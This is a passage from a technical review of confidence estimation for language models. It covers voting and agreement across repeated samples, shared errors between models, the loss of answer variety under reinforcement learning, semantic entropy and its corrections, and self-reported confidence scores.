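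The same pattern could also arise because a more accurate model gets a different set of problems wrong. With reasoning on, the 8B model had two or more wrong samples on only 25 MATH-500 problems, compared with 117 with reasoning off. Those 25 may be problems with one especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes had at least two wrong samples. Collision was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. The tenth, AMC at 32B, had only seven such problems, and it had shown by far the largest rise in the original comparison. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the difference shrank from 0.130 to 0.084, so the choice of problems explained some but not all of the effect there.

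Reasoning may correct occasional mistakes but leave those that a problem consistently causes, though the experiment does not test this explanation. Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers from nine Qwen and Llama models and drew 15 more samples for each question. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while errors that all 15 samples repeated stayed about as common or rose slightly. Semantic entropy, which also depends on variation between samples, was close to chance or worse at detecting the repeated errors.

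### What voting gains and loses

Voting also gets fewer problems wrong when models reason. In Althoubi's comparison, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the runs were right fell from 0.369 to 0.136 with reasoning on, and it fell for both models on every benchmark. This drop may be why agreement's AUROC was only slightly lower with reasoning on, even though the remaining errors were more uniform.

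The two effects roughly cancel in the overall benefit of voting. On MATH-500, going from one run to eight raised accuracy by 0.011 for the study's four reasoning models and by 0.035 for the other four. The reasoning models had less room to improve because they were already right about 95% of the time, and each group gained about a quarter of the improvement available to it. On problems where only a minority of runs were right, the right answer won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference is in the direction expected from higher collision, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

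One possible remedy is to give more weight to the runs that seem more confident. Althoubi tried this with each of the six signals in the linear formula for predicting correctness, and with the formula itself. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations beat plain voting after correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Weighting may still have a very small benefit, and these results don't cover methods that discard low-confidence runs altogether.

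Bahuguna's results suggest why weighting votes by token probabilities fails. Bahuguna ran Qwen2.5-7B 64 times on each GPQA-Diamond question and looked at the answers that disagreed with the majority. For these answers, the model typically favored the letter it chose over the next best by odds of hundreds of millions to one. These probabilities were slightly higher for right answers across the whole benchmark, but Bahuguna found no such difference among runs on the same question. A weighted vote relies on that difference within each question, and implicit answer conditioning would tend to remove it.

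Eight runs per problem is a small sample for these measurements. Collision is defined only when at least two of the eight answers are wrong, which excludes most problems for an accurate model. A problem counts as one the model mostly gets right if at least four of the eight answers are right, so the fall from 0.369 to 0.136 could be larger or smaller with more runs. More runs would also produce more close votes in which weighting could change the result.

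### Large majorities that are wrong

Ding tested how reliable large majorities are, using 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 runs per question. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 reached an agreement of 0.8 or more on 77% of questions, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The model was wrong on 52% of questions overall, so accepting only the high-agreement answers reduced the error rate only slightly. High agreement was a better sign of a correct answer for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. That model was wrong on 42% of questions overall but on 28% of those with high agreement.

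The data came from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. Nobody recorded the exact model versions or the times of the runs. Ding later repeated part of the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and a fixed prompt. GPT-4.1's repeated answers again agreed more than the mini model's, with average agreement of 0.89 against 0.82, although both models answered 48% of the questions correctly. That supports the main finding, but the sample is too small to confirm that GPT-4.1's agreement is also worse at ranking answers. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and has no reasoning training, so the 48% figure shouldn't be applied to current reasoning models.

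Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from where the options appear. Ding gave 48 GPQA questions to both models in the original order and in two random orders, again with 50 runs each. The majority answer had the same text in all three orders for only 35% of questions with the mini model and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models avoided the letter D whichever option it labeled, choosing it about 15% of the time instead of an even 25%. The mini model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, though with so few questions the confidence intervals overlap. Runs that use one fixed order can therefore agree partly because of a shared position bias. Shuffling the options between runs and counting votes by option text would remove this source of false agreement.

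Bahuguna found that the majority answers of two small models were even less informative. The table shows how often the majority answer was right on GPQA-Diamond, with about 64 runs per question.

| Agreement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 questions |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% of 83 questions | 33.3% of 84 questions |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 52.5% of 59 questions | 28.6% of 35 questions |

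For Qwen, accuracy stood out only in the highest band of agreement, and even there the majority answer was wrong almost half the time. For Llama, agreement had no visible relation to accuracy. But Llama was right in only 27% of single runs, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little knowledge for any score to detect.

Bahuguna found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Both can happen because voting amplifies whatever lead an answer already has. If 30% of runs give the right answer and 50% give one particular wrong answer, a single run is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 64 runs is almost never right. If 40% of runs are right and the rest split evenly among three wrong options, the vote is nearly always right. The count of harmed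 questions overstates the practical damage because it includes very small losses, such as a drop in accuracy from 5% to zero. Qwen's largest loss on a question was 47 percentage points, and its largest gain was 66.

Bahuguna could not explain why agreement failed on these questions. Althoubi proposes that reasoning concentrates the errors, but this can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3's errors on GPQA-Diamond already had a collision of more than 0.6 with reasoning off. The test probably contributes, because its wrong options were written to be plausible.

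Stronger models make fewer errors, but many of those errors are just as stable. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested models on finance questions, changing the order of the options, their labels and other details instead of only sampling again. According to Bahuguna's summary, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but 60% of their errors had a consistency of at least 0.8 across the variants. Highly consistent answers were probably still right most of the time because there were so few errors overall, but accepting every answer with a consistency of at least 0.8 would have let through more than half of the errors.

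### Agreement between different models

If a model repeats its own mistakes, a different model might not share them. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This is encouraging, but the figure leaves out questions on which Llama gave that wrong answer only some of the time.

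Less strict ways of counting shared errors find many more of them. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected from how often each model chose each letter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models and found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, which are the ones people would most want to combine. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on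 98.4% of the questions.

How much a second model helps depends on its accuracy as well as its independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest case, in which two models judge whether the same claim is true. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

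p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of the two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured those two average correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using one type of classifier that classifies claims as true or false from a model's internal activations. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, the shares were 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. True-or-false claims are a hard test of agreement as a confidence measure, because two models that are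 both wrong must give the same answer, whereas they can give different wrong answers to an open-ended question.

When models vote, their accuracy also matters more than their variety. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) formed every possible trio from 15 models. On MMLU-Pro, a trio's vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Among models of similar quality, three different models beat three runs of the best one by 2.7 points on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 between runs of one model.

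There are also questions that no available model gets right. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger pool failed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2.1%. A vote can't be right on such problems, though the models will show high agreement only if they give the same wrong answer.

A second model can also check an answer without generating its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) passes the first model's answer through a second model once and measures how improbable the answer's tokens are under the second model. On MMLU, this measure had a higher AUROC than the first model's own entropy in 12 of 15 model pairs. The method takes far less compute than repeated sampling but needs the second model's token probabilities. If the second model's input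 also included the first model's reasoning trace, the trace might make the answer probable under the second model too.

### How training reduces variety

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer and an algorithm raises the probability of those a checker marks correct. This can reduce the variety among repeated answers, which agreement depends on as a confidence measure. The training may raise agreement in both modes of Althoubi's on-off comparison, but it does not explain the differences between them, because both modes use the same trained weights.

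Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models this way and sampled 256 responses per question before and after. The entropy of the responses fell, and the effect on accuracy depended on how hard the question was. Of the MATH-500 questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had answered correctly in 65 to 128 of the 256 responses, 83% were answered correctly more than half the time after training. Of those it had answered correctly only one to four times, 17% were never answered correctly afterwards. Kim and colleagues attribute this pattern to the training algorithm. When every solution in a training group is wrong, the question has no influence on the update, so changes driven by easier questions can eliminate its rare right answers. Sampling more responses for the vote can't recover them.

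The loss of variety affects meaning as well as wording. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, compared two models trained on another model's reasoning traces with versions then trained further with reinforcement learning. They sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 points in mathematical solutions and grouped the continuations by meaning. After reinforcement learning, there were about two fewer groups on average for Qwen3-8B and eight fewer for Gemma-3-12B.

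In a maze experiment, Qwen3-8B solved 7.6% of mazes before reinforcement learning and 13.0% after it. When the software blocked moves into walls, the model solved 62.6% before training and 39.2% after it. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to avoid illegal moves but had also made it less likely to try alternative legal ones.

These results don't show directly that agreement becomes less trustworthy. The mathematical part of *BODHI* starts from correct solutions and measures reasoning steps, not final answers. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also reports less variety after training on all six of its mathematics benchmarks, but only among correct solutions. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) observes that falling entropy can mean the model has dropped errors or redundant phrasing as well as valid strategies.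 If mainly errors disappear, high agreement becomes better evidence that an answer is correct. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives some reason for concern, because it finds that larger drops in entropy during training are associated with worse calibration.

The risk is clearest when training rewards agreement itself. Some methods reward each solution that matches the majority so that they don't need known answers. *JURY-RL* (2026) analyses what happens under a common algorithm called GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight solutions agree, each of the seven gets an adjusted reward of about 0.38, while the eighth gets about -2.65. As the majority grows, the penalty for disagreeing increases without limit, and the model moves towards giving a single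 answer whether or not it is right. High agreement in such a model is therefore weak evidence of correctness.

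## Semantic entropy and other measures of difference in meaning

Measuring agreement requires software to recognize when two answers are the same. That is easy for numbers and option letters, but free-form answers rarely match word for word. If a model answers "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" four times and "London" once, exact matching puts agreement at 0.5, although nine of the ten answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses these proportions to show how wording affects entropy. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94, and merging the two Paris wordings lowers it to 0.33.

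Looser matching of the text doesn't solve the problem, because a tiny difference can change the meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. A model sometimes answers "KRAS G12C", which is right, and sometimes "KRAS G12D", which is wrong. Those two answers differ by one letter, less than "Paris" and "It's Paris", which mean the same thing.

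### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, groups the sampled answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other, meaning that each must be true whenever the other is. The test includes the question because "Paris" isn't a statement on its own, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

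Testing entailment in both directions separates vague answers from precise ones. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but "1998" does not entail the exact date. This test can be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the date and others only the year. These went into separate groups, which raised the entropy, although the difference probably didn't matter for that question.

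Grouping ten answers by meaning usually doesn't require comparing all 45 pairs. The software takes the answers one at a time, compares each with a single member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. This shortcut assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A classifier's judgments don't always satisfy this assumption, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

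Kuhn and colleagues tested entailment with DeBERTa-large, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters. They labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the classifier's grouping decisions were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 with a short prompt instead. Splitting paraphrases by mistake raises the entropy, while merging different meanings lowers it.

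Farquhar and colleagues then sampled ten answers per question from six LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models on five sets of questions. Across the 30 combinations, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. The models answered in a single sentence, with no reasoning trace. Sentences can vary a lot in wording, so the advantage of grouping is probably smaller when answers are only a word or a number.

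### Ten answers, counted and weighted

The simplest version of semantic entropy only counts answers, so it works with black-box access. If n_c of K answers fall into group c, then

Semantic entropy = −Σ (n_c / K) log(n_c / K)

with the sum running over the groups. Suppose ten answers form groups of 6, 3 and 1. The three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). If the other four answers all differ, the groups are 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the entropy is 0.31 + 4 × 0.23 = 1.23 nats. Agreement is 0.6 in both cases because it ignores how the minority answers are spread.

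This extra detail doesn't always make entropy the better score. If the ten answers split evenly between two meanings, the entropy is 0.69, lower than for either set of groups above, so entropy ranks the even split as the most certain of the three. But if the question has only one right answer, at least half of the runs in an even split are wrong. Agreement seems to rank the three cases more sensibly for judging the majority answer.

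High entropy can also come from a question with many right answers. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) built a set of 131 such questions, some with hundreds of acceptable answers. A model able to produce all the right answers to a question could give a different one every time and have the highest possible entropy.

The other main version of semantic entropy weights each answer by its token probabilities. For an answer a with L tokens and probability P(a), the weight of its group is

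Weight of group c = Σ P(a)^(1/L)

with the sum running over the answers in the group. As in perplexity, the exponent 1/L removes the penalty on long answers. Dividing each group's weight by the total gives the probabilities that replace n_c / K in the entropy formula. For example, if two sampled answers mean "Paris" and have length-adjusted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and a third means "Lyon" and has 0.4, the groups get probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.50, compared with 0.64 from counting alone.

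Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well. Their weighted formula differs slightly from the original by Kuhn and colleagues, which averaged the groups' negative log-probabilities with equal weight. For groups with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the original formula gives 1.34 and the weighted one gives 0.90, so values from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

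If the weighted version uses only the probabilities of the final answers, it should give nearly the same result as counting, because these probabilities are all close to 1 after a reasoning trace. For the ten traces described earlier that split evenly between "2" and "3", semantic entropy is 0.69, whereas Monte Carlo sequence entropy is 0.01.

Both versions depend on the sampling temperature. The software divides the model's raw token scores by this number before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature makes repeated answers more alike. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that researchers usually set the temperature by habit. They fitted one temperature per model on a set of labelled questions, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and short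 factual answers. This improved the ranking and calibration of probabilities assigned to meanings, and did better than methods that fit a separate temperature for every token.

Lamb and colleagues also changed which answer the score applies to. Farquhar and colleagues had used semantic entropy to predict whether a separate answer, generated at low temperature, was right, but that answer may not belong to the largest group. Lamb and colleagues instead chose the final answer from the distribution over meanings, which gave a better ranking of right and wrong answers.

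### Degrees of similarity

Entailment grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about every pair of answers, even when the two partly agree. Kernel language entropy instead uses a table of similarities between all pairs. It then computes the table's von Neumann entropy, as Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*. In the simplest case, this means dividing the K-by-K table for K answers by K, finding its eigenvalues λ, and computing −Σ λ log λ.

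If every similarity is either 0 or 1, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the answers. Groups of 6, 3 and 1 have eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is again 0.90. The two measures differ when answers are partially similar. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, whereas their semantic entropy would be 0 if they were grouped as having the same meaning and 0.69 if they were not.

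However, graded similarity can make the score depend on wording again. Suppose ten answers all mean the same thing, but differences in wording give every pair a similarity of 0.8. One eigenvalue is 0.82 and the other nine are each 0.02, so the entropy is 0.87, almost as high as for ten answers with three different meanings. Practical versions first pass the similarities through a kernel function, whose settings determine how much small differences count.

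Semantic nearest neighbor entropy also works without grouping the answers. It measures how similar each answer is to the others, so a near-paraphrase of the rest adds less uncertainty than an unrelated answer. McCabe and colleagues point out that users have to choose a similarity function and a scale for it, and that such scores are harder to interpret than a count of meanings.

Semantic density, which Qiu and Miikkulainen proposed in 2024, measures how concentrated the sampled answers are in meaning around one particular answer. It can therefore give different scores to two answers to the same question, whereas semantic entropy gives a single score for the whole set.

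Raveendran and colleagues also group the answers, but without the entailment test. They turn each answer, together with its question, into an embedding, a vector positioned so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into groups and picks one actual answer to represent each group, which makes the grouping easy to inspect. The software tries different numbers of groups, rejects any result with a loose group, and looks for groups that are compact and far apart.

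The results were competitive with entailment grouping on four models of about 7 billion parameters. But Raveendran and colleagues tuned the clustering thresholds on labelled answers for each model and dataset, while standard semantic entropy needs no labels. Their procedure also forms at least two clusters unless the vectors are practically identical, so even ten paraphrases of one answer can get a positive entropy. If all ten are equally probable, a split of nine and one gives 0.33.

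*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) also allows for differences in wording, within a single run. At each step of the answer, the method adds together the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings, such as "TV" and "television", then multiplies these sums across steps as MSP does with ordinary token probabilities. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised AUROC from 0.770 to 0.827 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 0.891 to 0.902 on TriviaQA.

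The method avoids repeated sampling but needs the model's token probabilities and embeddings. It is also unlikely to help much after a reasoning trace, because by then the other tokens have almost no probability to pool.

### The bias from small samples

Estimates of semantic entropy tend to be too low when the sample is small. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, so the true entropy is 0.69. Two runs give the same answer half the time, for an estimate of 0, and different answers half the time, for an estimate of 0.69. The average estimate is therefore 0.35, half the true value. With ten runs the bias is much smaller in this example, but it can still be large if the model has many possible answers. Ten runs can never give an estimate above log 10, or 2.30.

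The main cause is that some meanings never appear in the sample. McCabe and colleagues borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. The number of groups that contain only one answer, f₁, gives a clue. If many meanings appeared only once, more samples would probably turn up new ones. The estimated coverage of the sample is

C = 1 − f₁ / K

and the corrected entropy, known as the Chao–Shen estimator, is

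Corrected entropy = −Σ C p_c log(C p_c) / (1 − (1 − C p_c)^K)

where p_c is the observed share n_c / K. Multiplying by C sets aside some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a group of that size appears at least once in K runs, so dividing by it gives extra weight to rare groups. Dividing the observed number of groups by C also gives an estimate of the total number of meanings.

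| Groups among ten answers | Agreement | Semantic entropy | Corrected entropy | Estimated number of meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 3.3 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 1.84 | 8.3 |

The correction changes the last row most because four of its five meanings appeared only once. It fails if all ten answers differ, since C is then 0. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with EigV, which estimates the number of meanings from graded similarities. Their hybrid method uses the larger of the two estimates, or EigV alone when all the answers differ.

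To test the corrections, McCabe and colleagues compared estimates from ten samples with semantic entropy computed from token probabilities and 100 samples. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error of the uncorrected estimates ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across five models. The hybrid method reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83. The improvement was much smaller where the uncorrected error was already small. For Gemma-3-12B on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages, the error fell from 0.09 to 0.06.

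A more accurate entropy estimate matters for selective answering only if it changes how answers are ranked. The hybrid entropy ranked answers better than the other count-based versions of semantic entropy. More surprisingly, two estimates of the number of meanings did better than all but one of the other black-box methods tested. Knowing roughly how many different answers a model might give may be enough to flag errors, even without knowing how often it would give each one.

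### Final answers or whole traces

When a model reasons before answering, we can group its runs by final answer or by whole reasoning trace. If the answers are numbers or option letters, grouping them requires no entailment test, and count-only semantic entropy is the entropy of the votes. Whole traces contain more information but are much harder to group. Two correct solutions can use different methods, and a longer one can make claims that a shorter one leaves out, so traces that reach the same answer may not entail each other.

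Weighting whole traces by their token probabilities creates another problem. If one trace has a log-probability 10 higher than another, its unadjusted probability is about 22,000 times as large. A single trace can then get nearly all the weight and bring the entropy close to zero, however much the answers differ. Adjusting for length avoids this but makes the weights more equal, so the result is closer to counting how many traces give each answer.

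Farquhar and colleagues dealt with a similar difficulty in long answers by splitting them into claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was its average semantic entropy over those questions. This score ranked true and false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was true. The same approach could compare steps of a reasoning trace, but it would require many more model calls.

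*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that asked only for an answer with prompts that asked for reasoning first. This doesn't directly test whether to group runs by final answer or by whole trace, which would require grouping the same runs both ways. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The first number in each pair is without reasoning and the second is with it.

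| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.70 → 0.81 | 0.46 → 0.74 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.51 → 0.73 | 0.47 → 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.60 → 0.69 | 0.55 → 0.41 |

Reasoning improved semantic entropy for every model on TriviaQA and GSM8K. Ou and colleagues suggest that the samples vary in their reasoning steps as well as their answers, and that both kinds of variation are informative. But reasoning also changed the answers themselves. Without it, Qwen3-1.7B got almost every GSM8K problem wrong, and its AURC was 0.98, compared with 0.16 with reasoning. The semantic entropy value of 0.46 without reasoning therefore rests on very few correct answers, and its margin of error includes chance.

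The below-chance results on HumanEval are harder to dismiss. With reasoning, three of the four models had an AUROC of about 0.41, which is below 0.5 by roughly twice the reported margin of error. All three worked on the same 164 problems, so their results aren't independent. One plausible cause is that entailment is a poor test for computer programs. Two programs can do the same thing with very different code, and a small change to a program can break it. Running the programs on the same inputs and grouping them by output would test equivalence more directly.

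The way Ou and colleagues computed the entropy may also have contributed. With reasoning, counting the distinct meanings gave a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for all four models on both GSM8K and HumanEval. For Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the count scored 0.87 and semantic entropy 0.74. Their semantic entropy uses token probabilities and the count doesn't, so weighting the responses may have lowered the AUROC. Anyone applying semantic entropy to a reasoning model should at least compare it with the count-only version over final answers.

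### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so another run may well give a different one. They state that it does not help with systematic errors, such as a misconception learned from the training data. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, all its answers fall into one group and the entropy is 0, the value for complete certainty.

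An error that every sample repeats has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, so no right answer can rank above it. A right answer whose entropy is also 0 ties with the error and counts as half a correctly ordered pair, while any other right answer ranks below it. AUROC on these errors is therefore half the share of right answers with zero entropy. It is 0.45 if 90% of right answers have zero entropy, and it can never exceed 0.5. This explains why semantic entropy did so badly on the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues collected.

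An overall AUROC can hide this failure if most errors vary between runs. Suppose semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.90 on errors that vary and 0.45 on errors that every run repeats. The overall AUROC is 0.81 if repeated errors make up 20% of the total, and 0.63 if they make up 60%. Repeated errors made up a larger share of errors in the larger models that Tan and colleagues tested, so semantic entropy can become a worse score as models improve, even if its AUROC on each kind of error stays the same.

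Graded similarity and small-sample corrections don't help when the model repeats the same wrong answer. If all ten answers are identical, every similarity is 1. No group contains only one answer, so the estimated coverage is complete and the corrected entropy is also 0. More samples help only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. Changing the input between runs, for example by rewording the question or altering an image, can expose some errors that depend on the exact input, but if a misconception leads to the same answer every time, the entropy will still be 0.

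## Asking the model how confident it is

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every run, agreement and semantic entropy both give that answer the highest possible confidence. A model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right doesn't depend on its answers varying, so it could in principle be low for such an error. It also takes less compute than those measures, because it needs only one reasoning trace.

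### A number or a "yes"

The simplest method is to prompt the model for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100, then use software to extract the number from the reply. Some researchers offer labelled classes instead. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes the model's earlier answer and lists ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Both methods work with black-box access, but models tend to use only a few of the available values. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), Gemma 4 31B gave a numeric confidence of 100 on more than 98% of MMLU-Pro questions, so almost all of its answers were tied and couldn't be ranked against each other.

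The other procedure comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model first answers the question. A second prompt then repeats the question with the proposed answer and asks whether that answer is true or false. Later versions often ask for "yes" or "no". The score is the probability of "yes", normalized so that the two options add up to 1:

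Self-reported confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model puts 0.6 on "yes", 0.2 on "no" and the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Probabilities of 0.006 and 0.002 would give the same score, so it helps to check that the model was likely to answer with one of the two words.

This score is still a token probability, but the token expresses a judgment about the answer. Alternative wordings such as "10 cents" and "$0.10" therefore no longer split the probability, and a longer answer no longer directly lowers the score.

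Kadavath and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. The models were also worse at judging their own answers than answers from smaller models. Showing a model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them helped on short-answer tasks but helped less on programs and worked mathematical solutions. The extra samples give the model some of the evidence that agreement-based measures use.

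*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compares this probe with sequence probability, the probability of the answer's own tokens. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.708 and sequence probability 0.479. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, length-adjusted sequence probability did slightly better than the probe, with 0.670 against 0.639. The comparison is rough because the probe was applied to a single greedy answer, while each of the other scores was used to choose an answer from up to four samples.

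Their results also show that the form of the question matters. When a model was asked to pick the best of its sampled answers, the probability of its choice ranked answers poorly as a confidence score, because an answer can easily beat three bad alternatives and still be wrong. Adding a "none of the above" option and using its probability as a sign of doubt raised AUROC from 0.545 to 0.676 for the small model Ministral-3-3B on MMLU. GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate as Ministral on each dataset, yet on two of the three, Ministral's best self-evaluation scores ranked its own answers better than GPT-4.1's scores ranked GPT-4.1's answers.

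Reasoning can distort the yes-no probe in two ways. If the second prompt includes the original trace, the model judges the answer after reading an argument for it. If the model reasons again before it writes "yes" or "no", the new trace may determine the verdict, as the first trace determined the answer. A single check could then give "yes" a probability close to 0 or 1 even if repeated checks would split evenly between "yes" and "no". Welch and colleagues avoid both problems by showing the model only the question, image and answer and asking for an immediate "yes" or "no", but their results for vision-language models were mixed.

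The model also states its confidence after the reasoning trace, but the number need not be close to 100. If the model considers several answers in the trace and is left with doubts, it can reasonably state "60". The token probabilities of "60" may be near 1, but they don't affect the score, which is the stated number.

### Whether reasoning improves the number

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with versions that don't use extended reasoning. Each model solved a question, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten confidence classes. In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning models did better on all three measures used: ECE, AUROC and the Brier score (the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong).

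The table shows three of the pairs on two sets of factual questions. Each cell lists the ordinary model's number first, then the reasoning model's.

| Model pair | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | NonambigQA, ECE | NonambigQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
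| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

Better accuracy doesn't explain these gains. GLM-Z1's accuracy on NonambigQA was 7 percentage points lower than GLM-4's, but its ECE and AUROC were better. Qwen3's stated confidence was also better with thinking mode on than off, so differences in training aren't the only cause. But two of the three pairs gained little in ranking quality, which matters most for selective answering.

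In the three exceptions, all on multiple-choice tests, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to a cue in the format. The ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and they had to pick the nearest one. Yoon and colleagues call this advantage unearned. It still helps someone filter answers to such a test, but it would disappear on open-ended questions.

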